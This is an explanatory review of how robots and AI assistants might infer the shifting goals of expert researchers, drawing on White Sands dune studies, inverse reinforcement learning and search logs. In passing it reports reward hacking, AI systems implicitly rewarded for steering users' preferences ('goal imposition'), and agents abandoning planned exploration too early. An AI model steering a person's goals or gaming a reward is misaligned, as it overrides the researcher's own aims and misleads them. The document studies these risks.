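# Inferring the Shifting Goals of Expert Users During Open-Ended Research Tasks

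## What it means for a researcher's goal to change during a task

In open-ended research, people start work before they have fully defined the question. A scientist surveying a site, or an analyst opening a new dataset, begins with a broad aim, learns something, and often ends up pursuing a question they did not start with. Software now takes part in this work. Robots suggest where to take the next sample, search engines rank papers, and AI research assistants read, calculate and draft. To be useful, these systems need to estimate what the researcher is trying to find out, and that estimate becomes outdated whenever the researcher's aim changes. Research on how to notice and follow such changes draws on psychology, statistics, robotics and human-computer interaction.

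Fieldwork on the gypsum dunes of White Sands, New Mexico, offers an example. A team led by Douglas Jerolmack and Feifei Qian used a six-legged robot, RHex, to measure how strongly sand resists a dragging leg, a proxy for how easily wind erodes it. Earlier research suggested that this resistance would rise with moisture and then level off. It rose from the dry crest towards the wetter ground between the dunes until moisture reached about 3%, then fell slightly, which nobody had expected. Wilson, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Spatially and temporally distributed data foraging decisions in disciplinary field science*, credit the discovery to the team's ability to take many measurements and adjust the plan on the spot.

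The rest of this example is invented. A geologist has been walking down that dune, sampling at even intervals. When she sees the dip in the readings, she stops, walks back and takes several more measurements in the wet sand.

Her *goal* is what she is trying to achieve or find out at a given moment. At first she wanted to learn how strength varies along the slope, and now she wants to learn whether wet sand really weakens. A *goal shift* is a change of goal within one task, whether or not the person announces it. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a supervisor of sampling robots first cares equally about mapping two soil properties, then wants to test one hypothesis, and then another.

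### Objectives and rewards

An algorithm cannot work directly with a goal like "find out whether wet sand weakens". It needs a *reward function*, which represents the goal by assigning a number to each possible action or outcome.

Translating a researcher's objective into a reward loses a good deal. Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop*, an opinion piece on automated electron microscopes, distinguish the two. The objective is the overall purpose of an experiment. Nobody has formalised it, and how far an experiment served it often becomes clear only much later, after other experiments and some theoretical work. A reward is a number available during the work. Some rewards, such as image sharpness, are available at every step, while others, such as having learned how a material's structure relates to its properties, may be available only at the end of a session. Some experiments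 also turn out to serve objectives that no one had in mind when they began.

On the dune, the objective might be to understand how wind shapes the landscape, and a step-by-step reward might be how much each sample reduces uncertainty about strength along the slope. A goal sits between the two. When the geologist turns back, her objective stays the same, but the reward no longer fits her goal. A repeat measurement in well-covered ground scores close to zero for surveying but high for testing the dip. A robot still maximising the old reward would urge her to keep going. Kalinin and colleagues warn of reward hacking, the pursuit of a nominally correct reward that fails to match the objective. After a goal shift, a reward that was sensible an hour earlier can fail in much the same way.

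### Four explanations for the same behaviour

An observer sees only that the geologist walked back to the wet sand. At least four different things could explain it.

She may have meant to examine the wet end all along and never told anyone. In that case her goal has not changed, and the observer has only learned of it. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, calls an intent "underexpressed" when the person has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it. A simple question would have revealed hers.

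She may have revised her goal. An hour ago she wanted a map of the slope, but the dip gave her a reason to want something else. Asking her at the start would not have helped, because her answer, though truthful, would now be out of date.

Or she may have arrived wanting little more than to look at the dune, and formed her question as the readings came in. Ram and colleagues call this kind of intent "indeterminate". She would accept some options and reject others, but she forms these preferences as she encounters the options. They distinguish this from cases where any reasonable choice will do, such as which of two identical spots to sample. Indeterminate intent seems to be common. In the formative study for *DuetUI* (2025), a system in which people and an AI agent build interfaces together, all 12 participants stated their goals in phases, and seeing a first result changed what they wanted.

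Clarifying questions work badly for goals that are still forming. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with simulated users who cannot name a preference until the model has asked about it specifically or shown an example. When the researchers prompted Llama to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked questions that the simulated users could not answer, and the share of intents discovered in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen offered concrete options under the same prompt, and its share in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results follow partly from the simulator's rules, which also assume that users already lean towards the intents they discover and never abandon one. The simulator therefore cannot represent a revised goal like the geologist's.

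The last possibility is that her goal has stayed the same and something else has changed. She may be repeating the readings because she suspects that the robot's leg slipped and wants to get her map right. Wilson and colleagues describe a real case on a forested hillslope in Philadelphia. A geoscientist planned four measurements at each of nine locations, saw how much they varied, and took four more at each location he reached, still pursuing the same question. Artificial agents can also change their behaviour while their goal stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) deals with an agent whose behaviour changes because it is still learning how to earn a fixed reward. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proposes that assistants store the relationships between a person's goals, partly so that they can tell desired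 outcomes from current methods.

### Exploring, confirming and the explore-exploit trade-off

The shift that matters most in research is between exploring and confirming. *Exploring* means gathering information broadly, before committing to a hypothesis. *Confirming* means gathering information to test a particular hypothesis, whether the result supports or refutes it. The word "confirming" is slightly misleading, since a geologist who goes back to the wet sand and finds that the dip disappears has still been confirming in this sense.

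The statistician John Tukey held that data analysis needs both an exploratory and a confirmatory phase, as *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* recounts. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, call these night science, which produces ideas, many of them false, and day science, which weeds out the false ones. The border between the phases is less sharp than these names suggest. Wilson and colleagues, for example, call a phase "exploratory" in which the scientist already has a working hypothesis and wants the minimum data needed to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that nobody can yet formally define exploration as a research activity. Any algorithm meant to detect exploration therefore detects a proxy for it, such as widely spread samples.

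Moving from exploring to confirming is easily confused with the explore-exploit trade-off in machine learning, where an agent chooses between the option that looks best so far (exploiting) and a less familiar one that might prove better (exploring). In that trade-off, the reward stays fixed, and exploration is only a way of collecting more of it. A robot searching for the strongest sand on the dune faces this choice throughout its search, but its goal never changes. When the geologist moves from exploring to confirming, what counts as a good sample changes. A system that interpreted her narrower search as exploitation would wrongly conclude that she had found what she wanted, when she had narrowed it because she doubted something she found.

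### Tools for inferring a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means estimating a person's reward function from the actions they choose. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an algorithm that infers what an expert cares about in a route from the routes they take across a city. Since people are inconsistent, most methods assume they are noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the better option. In the standard "softmax" formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R/σ), where R is the action's value to the person and σ sets the amount of noise.

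*Bayesian updating* uses such probabilities to infer goals. An observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible goal and raises it for the goals that made the observed action likely. Suppose the geologist repeatedly chooses between new ground and the wet sand. If she is surveying, new ground is worth 1 to her and the wet sand 0; if she is testing the dip, the values are reversed. With σ at 0.5, she picks the better option 88% of the time. An observer who starts out 80% sure that she is surveying should put the chance that she is testing at 65% after one return to the wet sand and at 93% after a second.

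The arithmetic looks decisive only because the example allows just two explanations. If we also allow for a surveyor who distrusts her readings, we can no longer conclude much from two returns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys what economists call the identification problem, in which many combinations of rewards and beliefs produce exactly the same behaviour. Researchers have inferred the beliefs of professional tennis players from where they serve, but only because it is safe to assume that the players want to win. With a scientist, both the reward and the beliefs are uncertain. Watching the same scientist in a sufficiently different environment can help, and so can asking her.

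Other tools help choose measurements. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that estimates an unknown curve or surface and its uncertainty at every point. Applied to the dune, it would estimate strength along the slope, with less uncertainty near the samples and more between them. *Active learning* means choosing the next measurement or question based on what the result is expected to reveal. *Designing Intelligent Instruments* (2016) describes a small LEGO robot that does this by always running the experiment with the largest expected gain in information.

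*Adaptive Sampling* (Kemna, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2021) combined the two tools in a simulated robot and compared it with eleven people across twelve scenarios. When the model's assumptions suited the field, the robot beat the average person and roughly matched the best one. When they suited it less well, neither the robot nor the people did better than random sampling. A wrong assumption about the goal causes a different problem, because the best next sample depends on the goal, and the data and the Gaussian process can be identical for two different goals. For a survey of the dune, the best next sample is where the band is widest. For a test of the dip, it is in the wet sand, where the "levels off" and "weakens" hypotheses predict different readings.

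An *assistance game* is a mathematical model in which a person and an assistant are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows that function. The assistant therefore has to infer the person's goal, and it gains by watching and asking. In the basic version, the person's reward function never changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a model in which people must discover their own preferences, though the underlying preferences are still fixed. The paper points out that this model leaves open how to help someone whose preferences would change even if they were fully informed.

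### The stationarity assumption

Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes the *stationarity assumption*, that one fixed reward function explains everything a person does in a task. This may be close enough for a driver's commute, but it is badly wrong for the geologist. Suppose she makes ten survey choices and then returns to the wet sand three times in a row. An observer who starts with even odds, uses the numbers above and assumes a single goal throughout will put the chance that she is testing the dip at less than one in a million, because the ten old choices outweigh the three new ones. Fitting one reward to all thirteen choices does no better. It gives her a mild, constant preference for new ground of about 0.6, when the true value was 1 for the first ten choices and −1 for the last three. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) argues more generally that a single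 stationary reward merges several objectives into one function in which they can't be distinguished. Newer algorithms include a *switch probability*, the assumed chance that the goal changes between one action and the next.

Some field evidence, also from White Sands, suggests that the assumption fails for real scientists. In *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)* (Wilson, Nachon and colleagues, 2026), a robot suggested sampling locations to three geoscientists. They accepted a suggestion in six of nine rounds, but never the one that scored highest on the algorithm's objectives. They also shifted the balance between gathering information and testing the hypothesis as data came in. Nine rounds is very little data, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

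The assumption that preferences are static can also distort what an assistant does. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), training methods that make this assumption may implicitly reward an AI system for changing users' preferences. This could lead to *goal imposition*, in which an assistant replaces or steers the expert's goal without their informed agreement.

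### What a missed shift costs

Suppose that before noticing the dip, the geologist had compared sand strength with twenty other variables, such as plant cover, grain size and slope angle. Suppose also that none of them has any real effect on sand strength, that the tests are independent, and that she uses the usual 5% significance threshold. Each test then has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the same calculation for five tests, where the chance is about 23%.

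She can run twenty comparisons while exploring, but she shouldn't report the one that "worked" as though she had set out to test it. She could divide the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.25% each, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%, or she could test the dip on another dune. Either way, someone has to know how many comparisons came before the hypothesis and when the goal changed. An assistant that missed the shift will give her a single impressive result without that history. Some developers try to prevent this with explicit rules. The instructions for *OmniScientist* (2026), an automated research system, require it to count every test it ran and forbid it to promote the best of many noisy tries.

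The opposite mistake is to treat someone who is still exploring as if she had settled on a question. Yanai and Lercher gave 33 students an invented dataset of body mass index and daily steps that showed a gorilla when plotted. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times higher for students without set hypotheses than for those given three to test, many of whom never plotted the data. *The data-hypothesis relationship* objects that spotting an irrelevant gorilla is not much like making a scientific discovery. That is fair, but skipping the plot would hide a real pattern too.

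Software can cause the same narrowing. Ruotsalo, Jacucci and colleagues (2015) warn in *Interactive Intent Modeling* that a literature search engine that always shows what currently looks most relevant can lock people into "context bubbles" set by what they already knew. Someone who starts by searching for "3D gestures" might never come across "pointing gestures".

AI agents working alone also tend to settle on an approach early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. One agent budgeted 42 hours for exploration but committed to the first of its three planned methods after five, having seen some positive results. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers, and a repeat of one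 project with an OpenAI model showed similar failures. No expert was steering these agents, so the study does not measure how far an assistant would narrow a scientist's search, but it suggests that an assistant with the same habits would press the geologist to test the first pattern in her readings while she was still looking around.

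## How expert scientists move from exploring to testing a hypothesis

Psychologists first studied how people move between exploring and testing by giving them laboratory puzzles small enough to record every step. In an experiment published in 1988, David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar gave adults a programmable toy vehicle and asked them to work out what one of its keys did. They described the task as *dual-space search*, because people had to search both a space of hypotheses (what the key might do) and a space of experiments (the programs they could run). Some participants, called theorists, reached the right hypothesis mainly by thinking, then ran a program to test it. Others, called experimenters, gave up on their early ideas, ran programs with no particular hypothesis in mind, and spotted the rule in the results.

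Taking a sample in the field takes much longer than running a program on a toy, and the scientist also has to decide where to take it. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2021 that four researchers with a robot at White Sands needed eight to ten hours to sample one line of about 100 metres from a dune's crest to the flat ground below. Their study and its follow-ups, mostly by overlapping teams, provide the most direct evidence of how working scientists change what they are sampling for.

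### Sampling plans, and how long scientists keep to them

In the 2021 study, 39 geoscientists used a computer simulation of the White Sands dune to test the hypothesis that sand's strength rises with moisture and then levels off, which the real readings had contradicted. Twenty collected data that fit the hypothesis, while the other 19 unknowingly collected data that contained the dip.

Before seeing any data, each participant planned where to sample and how many measurements to take. Thirty-four of the 39 spaced their locations roughly evenly, and all of them planned the same number of measurements at every location, usually three to five. Asked in the field whether there was a magic number of samples, one geoscientist had told the researchers, "Yes! It's four." Undergraduates with no geology training had the same habits but were less consistent, with 53 of 84 spacing their locations evenly.

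Participants could abandon their plans whenever the data gave them a reason to, but few did so quickly. Nine never changed their plans. Of the 30 who did, 23 finished the original plan first, and five of the seven who broke off early still visited every planned location in the end. This makes a scientist's goal harder to infer from her samples, because she may have a new question in mind for some time before it affects where she samples.

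Keeping to the plan was reasonable on this dune, because in simulations by Wilson and colleagues, evenly spaced samples showed more reliably than random ones how well the hypothesis fitted. That advantage depends on conditions changing gradually along the slope. The researchers suggested that scientists space samples evenly while exploring, then adapt or drop that approach when they want a more precise test.

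The geoscientist they followed on the Philadelphia hillslope described such a change. His evenly spaced samples broadly supported his expectation that soil gets stronger uphill. He said he would next concentrate on the zone where strength seemed to jump, and work across the slope instead of along it. When asked what would make them more confident, most participants in the simulation said they would sample other lines across the dunes. Researchers cannot observe that kind of next step in a task confined to one line.

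### 108 geoscientists on a simulated dune

Liu, Wilson and colleagues gave 108 geoscientists a similar task online to find out what replaces even spacing (*Understanding Human Dynamic Sampling Objectives to Enable Robot-assisted Scientific Decision Making*, 2023). All had at least a bachelor's degree in a related field. Their experience since then ranged from none to 51 years, so "expert" here includes some recent graduates.

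Everyone received the same hypothesis as in the 2021 study. The software randomly assigned 55 participants to data that supported it and 53 to data that contradicted it. Participants clicked on a drawing of the dune, divided into 22 locations from the crest to the far end of the flat ground, and entered how many measurements they wanted. The software returned the readings one location at a time. After each set, participants rated how confident they were that the data supported the hypothesis (very, moderately, slightly or not at all) or said they did not have enough information. They could change their plan at any point, or stop and give a verdict.

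The initial plans were similar to the earlier ones, with 102 participants spacing their locations evenly and 92 choosing a constant number of measurements. Most said they did this to capture the variation in the sand without taking more measurements than they needed. The researchers then compared how well two reward functions predicted where participants went when they departed from their plans.

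### Two ways to score the next sample

The *information reward* scores a location by how much a sample there would improve coverage of the dune. Liu and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to the samples each participant had collected. For every location x, it gives a variance σ²(x), which expresses how uncertain the estimated average at that location still is. They converted this into an information measure:

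I(x) = exp(−σ²(x))

The measure I(x) runs from 0 for a completely unknown location to 1 for a perfectly known one. A variance of 3 gives about 0.05, a variance of 1 gives 0.37, and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.90. The average of I(x) over all 22 locations is the *information level*, which measures how well the samples so far cover the site. The information reward at x is how much a sample there would raise that level.

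This measure accounts for both habits in the initial plans. Suppose a location starts with a variance of 10 and each measurement has a noise variance of 1. After n measurements the variance is 1/(0.1 + n), so the information measure is 0.40 after one measurement, 0.62 after two, 0.72 after three, 0.78 after four and 0.82 after five. If each measurement carries a penalty of 0.05, as in the researchers' own illustration, the fourth is just worth taking and the fifth is not. Noisier sand would justify a few more. Even spacing makes sense because each sample also reduces uncertainty at nearby locations, more so the closer they are, so samples crowded together mostly provide the same information.

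The second reward function uses the *discrepancy*, the gap between what the hypothesis predicts at a location and what the data so far suggest there:

D(x) = |y_H(x) − y(x)|

To calculate the discrepancy D at x, the algorithm first estimates the moisture there with a Gaussian process. It then fits a line that rises and levels off, the shape the hypothesis requires, to the measurements collected so far, and uses it to predict the strength y_H at that moisture. A second Gaussian process, which does not have to follow that shape, estimates the strength y from the data. If the flat part of the line is at 10 and the second process estimates 8 in the wet sand, the discrepancy there is 2. Because the algorithm refits the line to each participant's data, D measures how badly the shape of the hypothesis fits, and nobody has to guess the right strength in advance.

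Liu and colleagues used D to predict where participants would move, based on what they believed. The model predicted that participants who thought the data did not support the hypothesis would move to the largest discrepancy ("invalidation"), and that those who thought the data did support it would move to the smallest ("validation"). The researchers treat both as ways of testing the hypothesis, but they link only validation to confirmation bias.

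### The crossover

For each departure from a plan, the algorithm named up to three locations where a reward peaked. The researchers scored a prediction as 1 minus its distance from the chosen location, with distance expressed as a fraction of the 22 locations. The average scores were:

| Reward function | Information level below 0.5 | Information level above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.91 | 0.59 |
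| Discrepancy | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Participants who changed course while the dune was still poorly covered tended to go to the least-covered areas. Those who changed course later tended to choose locations based on their opinion of the hypothesis.

The confidence ratings fit this account. At low information levels, most participants said they did not have enough information to judge. They began to form opinions as coverage improved. By an information level of 0.8, most participants whose data fit the hypothesis poorly had no confidence in it, while most whose data fit it well had at least some.

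Another comparison, which does not use the accuracy score, rescaled the discrepancies at each step so that the least discrepant location scored 0 and the most discrepant scored 1. When participants had already covered much of the dune (an information level above 0.5), those who doubted the hypothesis chose locations with a median score of 0.89, while those who believed it chose locations with a median of 0.38. Below 0.5, the two groups did not differ significantly.

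### How far to trust the scores

The high accuracy scores are less impressive than they seem. A prediction that misses by two locations still scores 0.91. If scientists' choices were spread evenly along the slope, always naming the middle would score 0.75. The algorithm could name up to three locations, and the researchers do not explain in the article how they combined them. If only the closest one counted, three evenly spaced guesses would average about 0.92 without using any information about the scientist or the data. If they instead averaged all three distances, 0.92 would be impressive.

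The crossover is better evidence than either high score, because the scoring was lenient towards both reward functions and each still did clearly worse in one half of the range. The comparison is not entirely even, though, since the discrepancy reward used the participants' confidence ratings and the information reward did not. The score of 0.59 may also be partly due to geometry, because a Gaussian process tends to be least certain at the ends of a sampled line, and always guessing one end would score only about 0.5 against evenly spread choices. Even so, a scientist who still cared mainly about coverage would have gone to those ends, and many of these participants evidently went elsewhere.

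Liu and colleagues derived both the 0.5 threshold and the settings of the Gaussian process from the same 108 people whose choices the threshold was supposed to explain, and they did not test the rule on a new group. The threshold describes this sample on this dune and may well differ for another task. The rule also doesn't account for an individual who starts testing early. An assistant that followed it would predict her goal from how much data she had, without learning anything from what she did.

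A more serious limitation is that each participant seems to contribute only one data point, the first departure from the plan. The study therefore compares people who departed early with people who departed late, and does not follow anyone from exploring to testing. In the 2021 study, most participants who changed course had finished their plans first. If the same was true here, the information level at departure depended largely on how thorough the plan was. Someone with a sparse plan would finish it with gaps left to fill, while someone with a dense plan would have none and could start testing the hypothesis.

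Perhaps each would have acted like the other in the same position, in which case the pattern reflects a shift that individuals go through. It is also possible that thorough planners are more inclined to check hypotheses and nobody shifted.

### A new goal, or the next step towards the old one?

Even if individual scientists did move from coverage to testing, their goal may have stayed the same. All 108 had one assignment from the start, to decide whether the hypothesis was true. A scientist who cared only about deciding correctly would first spread samples out, because the hypothesis describes the whole slope, and later concentrate on the wet end to check for a dip. A single fixed reward for a correct decision could therefore produce much the same crossover.

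The choices of participants who believed the hypothesis can help distinguish these accounts. Someone who wants the right verdict should sample where a dip would appear if there were one, whatever she currently believes, while someone who now wants to validate the hypothesis should sample where it already fits. The believers' median of 0.38 is far below the doubters' 0.89, but strict validation would have put it near 0, so the result does not show which account is right. The believers may have mildly preferred locations where the hypothesis already fit. They may also have ignored the discrepancy altogether, since data that fit a hypothesis well contain only small, random gaps, which the 0-to-1 scale magnifies.

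Liu and colleagues call the later aim "exploitation", but their model replaces the reward itself, so it describes a goal shift rather than the explore-exploit trade-off. Which account is right may not matter much if a robot only has to predict the next sample, but it matters a great deal if the robot uses the model to make suggestions. If a scientist believed a false hypothesis, a robot using the validation reward would suggest that she sample where the hypothesis fitted best, making her mistake harder to discover.

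### Failing to reject a false hypothesis

That mistake was common in the 2023 study. Of the 53 geoscientists whose data contradicted the hypothesis, 22 (42%) failed to reject it. Only six of the 55 with supporting data wrongly rejected it. The researchers interpret the sampling choices as confirmation bias, saying that most experts tended to choose locations that would confirm their beliefs over ones likely to contradict them. They propose that a robot could recognise this pattern and nudge the scientist to reconsider. This raises the separate question of whether an assistant should correct a goal it classifies as biased.

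The 2021 results cast doubt on whether this bias is a stable trait of geoscientists. On nearly the same task, participants erred in the opposite direction. Seven of the 20 with supporting data rejected the hypothesis, while only one of the 19 with contradicting data failed to reject it. Half of the eight who were wrong had relied on two or fewer measurements per location, and half had covered less than 60% of the moisture range. Their errors seem to come more from sparse sampling than from attachment to a belief.

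The difference between one in 19 and 22 in 53 is hard to attribute to chance, and Liu and colleagues do not discuss it. A change in procedure might have contributed. In 2021, participants gave a confidence rating only with their final verdict. In 2023, they had to rate the given hypothesis again after each set of readings, which could have kept their attention on it.

Some of the 22 may also have sampled well. The dip is slight, and someone who saw it could reasonably conclude that strength had roughly levelled off. After the task, the researchers showed participants plots of 220 measurements and asked them to judge those too. The answers could distinguish participants who never found the dip from those who saw it and dismissed it, but the article does not report them.

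### Weighing coverage against testing

Asking scientists about their aims during the task avoids some of these problems. *Human-robot teaming for real-time data foraging decisions* (2022), a conference abstract, describes a study in which geoscientists worked on a simulated dune and on a forested hillslope in Pennsylvania. They repeatedly chose their current aim from three options: covering more of the ground, covering more of the range of a variable such as moisture, or examining possible discrepancies with a hypothesis. A robot then suggested a location to suit that aim.

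This design lets researchers see the same person change aim. The abstract reports that how much information the scientist had collected and how well it fitted the hypothesis predicted the stated aims "reasonably well", but it gives no accuracy figures. One would expect this result if the 2023 crossover reflects what individuals do. The menu may also have shaped the answers, because a scientist who has to pick one aim cannot report that she is pursuing two.

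Covering a variable's range is different from covering the ground. A geologist who has sampled a slope evenly may still have no readings between 1% and 2% moisture, because moisture changes quickly over a few metres. To fill that gap, she has to return to ground she has already covered. Liu, Wilson and colleagues, in *Understanding Human Decision Making in Robot-Assisted Field Data Collection*, describe exploring as coverage of the variables. They had responses from 116 researchers, who probably overlap with the 108, so this is unlikely to be independent confirmation. The information reward in the 2023 study instead measures coverage of the ground. An algorithm that relied on it could misclassify the geologist's return as hypothesis testing when she was still exploring.

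Pursuing two aims at once may also be normal. In the 2023 study, both reward functions were less accurate predictors around the transition point, and the researchers suspected that participants were then balancing coverage against testing. A follow-up by Liu, Wilson and two colleagues, *Modelling Experts' Sampling Strategy to Balance Multiple Objectives During Scientific Explorations* (2024), found that scientists strike this balance based on how much they already know about the site and whether any available location offers a large potential reward.

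The second factor makes the timing of a goal shift less predictable. If opportunities matter, a geologist who sees a striking dip could start testing while half the slope is still unsampled. On a slope with no anomalies, she might keep surveying long after the information level had passed 0.5. An assistant would have to track what the site currently offers under each aim, as well as how many samples she has taken.

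When a scientist compromises between two goals, her choices may also not show that her priority has shifted. Suppose she values each location at w times its information score plus (1 − w) times its discrepancy score. Location A scores 1 for information and 0.1 for discrepancy, location B scores 0.1 and 1, and location C scores 0.7 on both. She will choose C whenever w is between one-third and two-thirds. If w falls from 0.6 to 0.4, her priority changes from coverage to testing, but she still picks C.

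### Trials with a robot in the field

The LASSIE trial at White Sands produced compromises of this kind. Three geoscientists each worked along a line from one dune across the flat ground to the next, testing the hypothesis that the ground would get stronger along the way. They chose the first locations themselves. Software on a tablet then suggested where each geoscientist should measure next, for two to four rounds, while cognitive scientists asked them why they accepted or rejected the suggestions.

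The scientists accepted six suggestions, none of them the top-scoring one, and all six were locations that served both information gathering and hypothesis testing to some extent. Because the balance between the two also shifted along the way, Wilson and colleagues conclude that no model with a single fixed weighting captures how experts reason. That finding points in the same direction as the 2024 study. But six acceptances in nine rounds are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 30% to 93%, and that range is calculated as if the rounds were independent, although several came from the same person. The scientists may also have had reasons for their choices that neither reward function represents.

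The supplement to the LASSIE paper makes the much stronger claim that the algorithms accurately predicted over 90% of the locations experts chose in all the simulations and field studies. This is hard to reconcile with the White Sands results. The claim may misread the 0.91 and 0.92 from 2023 as hit rates. Those numbers measure closeness, so an algorithm could score 0.91 without ever predicting the right location.

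In August 2025 the team made its second visit to White Sands, according to *Teaching Robots to Walk on Mars from the Sand of New Mexico* (2025). Rankin, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the resulting study the following March in *Robot-Assisted Exploration Decisions during a Planetary Analog Field Science Campaign*. Three scientists marked zones for the robot to explore, and software proposed changes to its route based on how stiff the ground was under its feet. Ian Rankin told Aerospace America that the robot's measurements helped the scientists decide where to collect more data. Because the scientists specified their own goals, this result supports robots that follow stated goals but does not test whether a robot can infer them.

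Work on Mount Hood, an Oregon volcano where bare ground gives way abruptly to patches of ice, showed how such an inference could go wrong. One geoscientist used a newer version of the system, which explained each suggestion by the objective it served. The geoscientist found the explanations helpful overall, and they revealed a mismatch. The robot's information reward came from experts who had sampled smooth slopes, so it assigned about equal value to information from every stretch of ground. The geoscientist was interested in the boundaries between patches, where conditions changed over a short distance, and saw little need for measurements in the middle of a patch.

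An assistant that saw only the samples could easily have misread this behaviour. Judging by the simulated dune, closely spaced measurements suggest that someone has stopped exploring and begun to test a hypothesis, but on patchy ground they may come from someone who is still exploring and knows where the information is.

This is why it matters that the LASSIE workflow collects feedback on both the robot's reasoning and its choice of location. A scientist may agree that she is exploring but know a better place to do it. She may also accept the location but reject the reasoning, because she wants a sample there for a different reason. If the robot recorded only that she accepted the location, it would treat its wrong guess about her goal as correct and base its next suggestion on it.

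## What searches, data analysis and chat records reveal about goals

Geoscientists in the field give clues to their goals by where they sample. Researchers at a computer leave other clues, such as the queries they type, the pages they open, the filters they set and the messages they send to an AI assistant. Software can easily record all of this, but most of it is ambiguous.

An ambiguous trace changes an observer's estimate of a user's goal only a little under Bayesian updating. Suppose people type a broad query 60% of the time when exploring and 40% of the time when confirming. An observer who starts with even odds should put the chance of exploring at 60% after one broad query. Five in a row would raise it to 88% if each were independent evidence. But the queries are rarely independent, because someone who likes short queries will type them whether she is exploring or confirming.

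### How ambiguous each signal is

A broad query may mean that someone is exploring, or it may be the first step towards something specific. *Interactive Intent Modeling for Exploratory Search* (Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues, 2018) describes "orienteering", in which people type a quick, imprecise query to reach roughly the right area, then move towards their target in small steps. Others "teleport" by starting with a precise query, which takes more effort and prior knowledge. The breadth of a query therefore depends partly on how well someone knows the vocabulary.

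What users ask for also depends on how well they know the tool. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from Asta, a research assistant built by the Allen Institute for AI. They classed 61.2% of users' first queries as broad topic exploration, but only 53.5% of queries sent after their tenth. The researchers attribute the drop to people learning to ask for more. An algorithm that labelled this trend a move from exploring to confirming would be wrongly treating practice with the software as progress in the research.

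A reformulated query is weak evidence that a user's goal has changed. About 19% of people who used Asta's question-answering tool, and 15% of those who used its paper finder, submitted near-duplicates of their earlier queries, typically within 16 minutes. Most of these made slight changes, such as adding a preferred format or language. The users seem to have kept the same goal and noticed only when they saw the first result that they had left out a requirement. Wording is also a poor guide to goals, since two people had less than a 20% chance of favouring the same search term in research that Ruotsalo and colleagues cited in 2015.

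The opposite error is also possible, because people can change their goal without changing their query much. Ruotsalo and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. A searcher may keep using her first keywords after her interest has changed, much as the geoscientists finished their sampling plans before departing from them.

Reading time is an imperfect measure of interest because it varies with the interface. In the 2018 experiment, described below, people using a conventional search system took an average of 113 seconds between actions, not counting typing, while people doing the same tasks with interactive keywords took about 60. Clicks can also reflect the interface rather than the user's goal. Between their first and fourth queries, users of Asta's question-answering tool became 27% more likely to open the evidence behind a statement.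 Haddad and colleagues think users were discovering that they could check claims this way, so the increase may not show a shift towards confirming. Over the same period, users of the paper finder clicked through to papers 24% less often, apparently because they already got enough information from the summaries.

A repeated query is as ambiguous as the geologist's repeated measurements, because the searcher may only want to get back to an earlier page. *Directing Exploratory Search with Interactive Intent Modeling*, by Ruotsalo, Peltonen and colleagues, is the first report of the same experiment. Repeats made up 4% of typed queries in the conventional system but 14% and 20% in the two interactive ones, and the researchers concluded that people were using repeated queries as shortcuts. Returning to old results is even more common. Half of the people who used Asta's question-answering tool reopened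 an earlier report, typically hours later, and the log is not enough to tell whether they had a new question or had forgotten the answer to the old one.

Filtering and drilling down narrow what a person sees, and trying to confirm an idea often does too. But the software may be causing the narrowing. A user caught in one of the "context bubbles" that Ruotsalo and colleagues warn about looks focused even if she would rather be exploring.

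Users express their goals more explicitly in chat messages. A request to propose research directions suggests that the user is exploring. A request to check a claim suggests that the user is confirming a hypothesis, but this depends on whose claim it is. A scientist who asks an assistant to recheck its own calculation is testing the assistant and may have no hypothesis of her own.

### Interactive intent modelling

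Because passive signals are so ambiguous, Ruotsalo and colleagues built SciNet, a search system that shows users its estimate of what they want and lets them correct it. They call this approach *interactive intent modelling*. SciNet searches more than 50 million scientific articles.

The user starts by typing a query, such as "3D gestures". The system finds matching articles and uses the top-ranked ones to make a first estimate of which keywords matter to the user. It displays these keywords on a radar-like screen with the user at the centre. The ten keywords with the highest estimated relevance appear in an inner circle, with the most relevant closest to the centre. Related keywords lie in similar directions.

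The user corrects the estimate by moving keywords. Dragging "gesture recognition" towards the centre raises its rating, up to 1, and dragging it off the radar lowers it to 0. Most people find it easier to recognise a useful term than to think of one, and judging a single keyword takes less effort than judging a whole article.

The system then estimates the relevance of all the other keywords, including those the user has never touched, with the formula

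v = a · r + (c/2)‖a‖

Here v is a keyword's score and r is the list of ratings so far. The list a contains a weight for each rated keyword, which the system calculates by regression from how much the rated keyword and the one being scored occur in the same articles. The first term is the predicted relevance. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the system show some keywords because the user's reaction to them would be informative. The size of the bonus depends on c, which the researchers set to 2.

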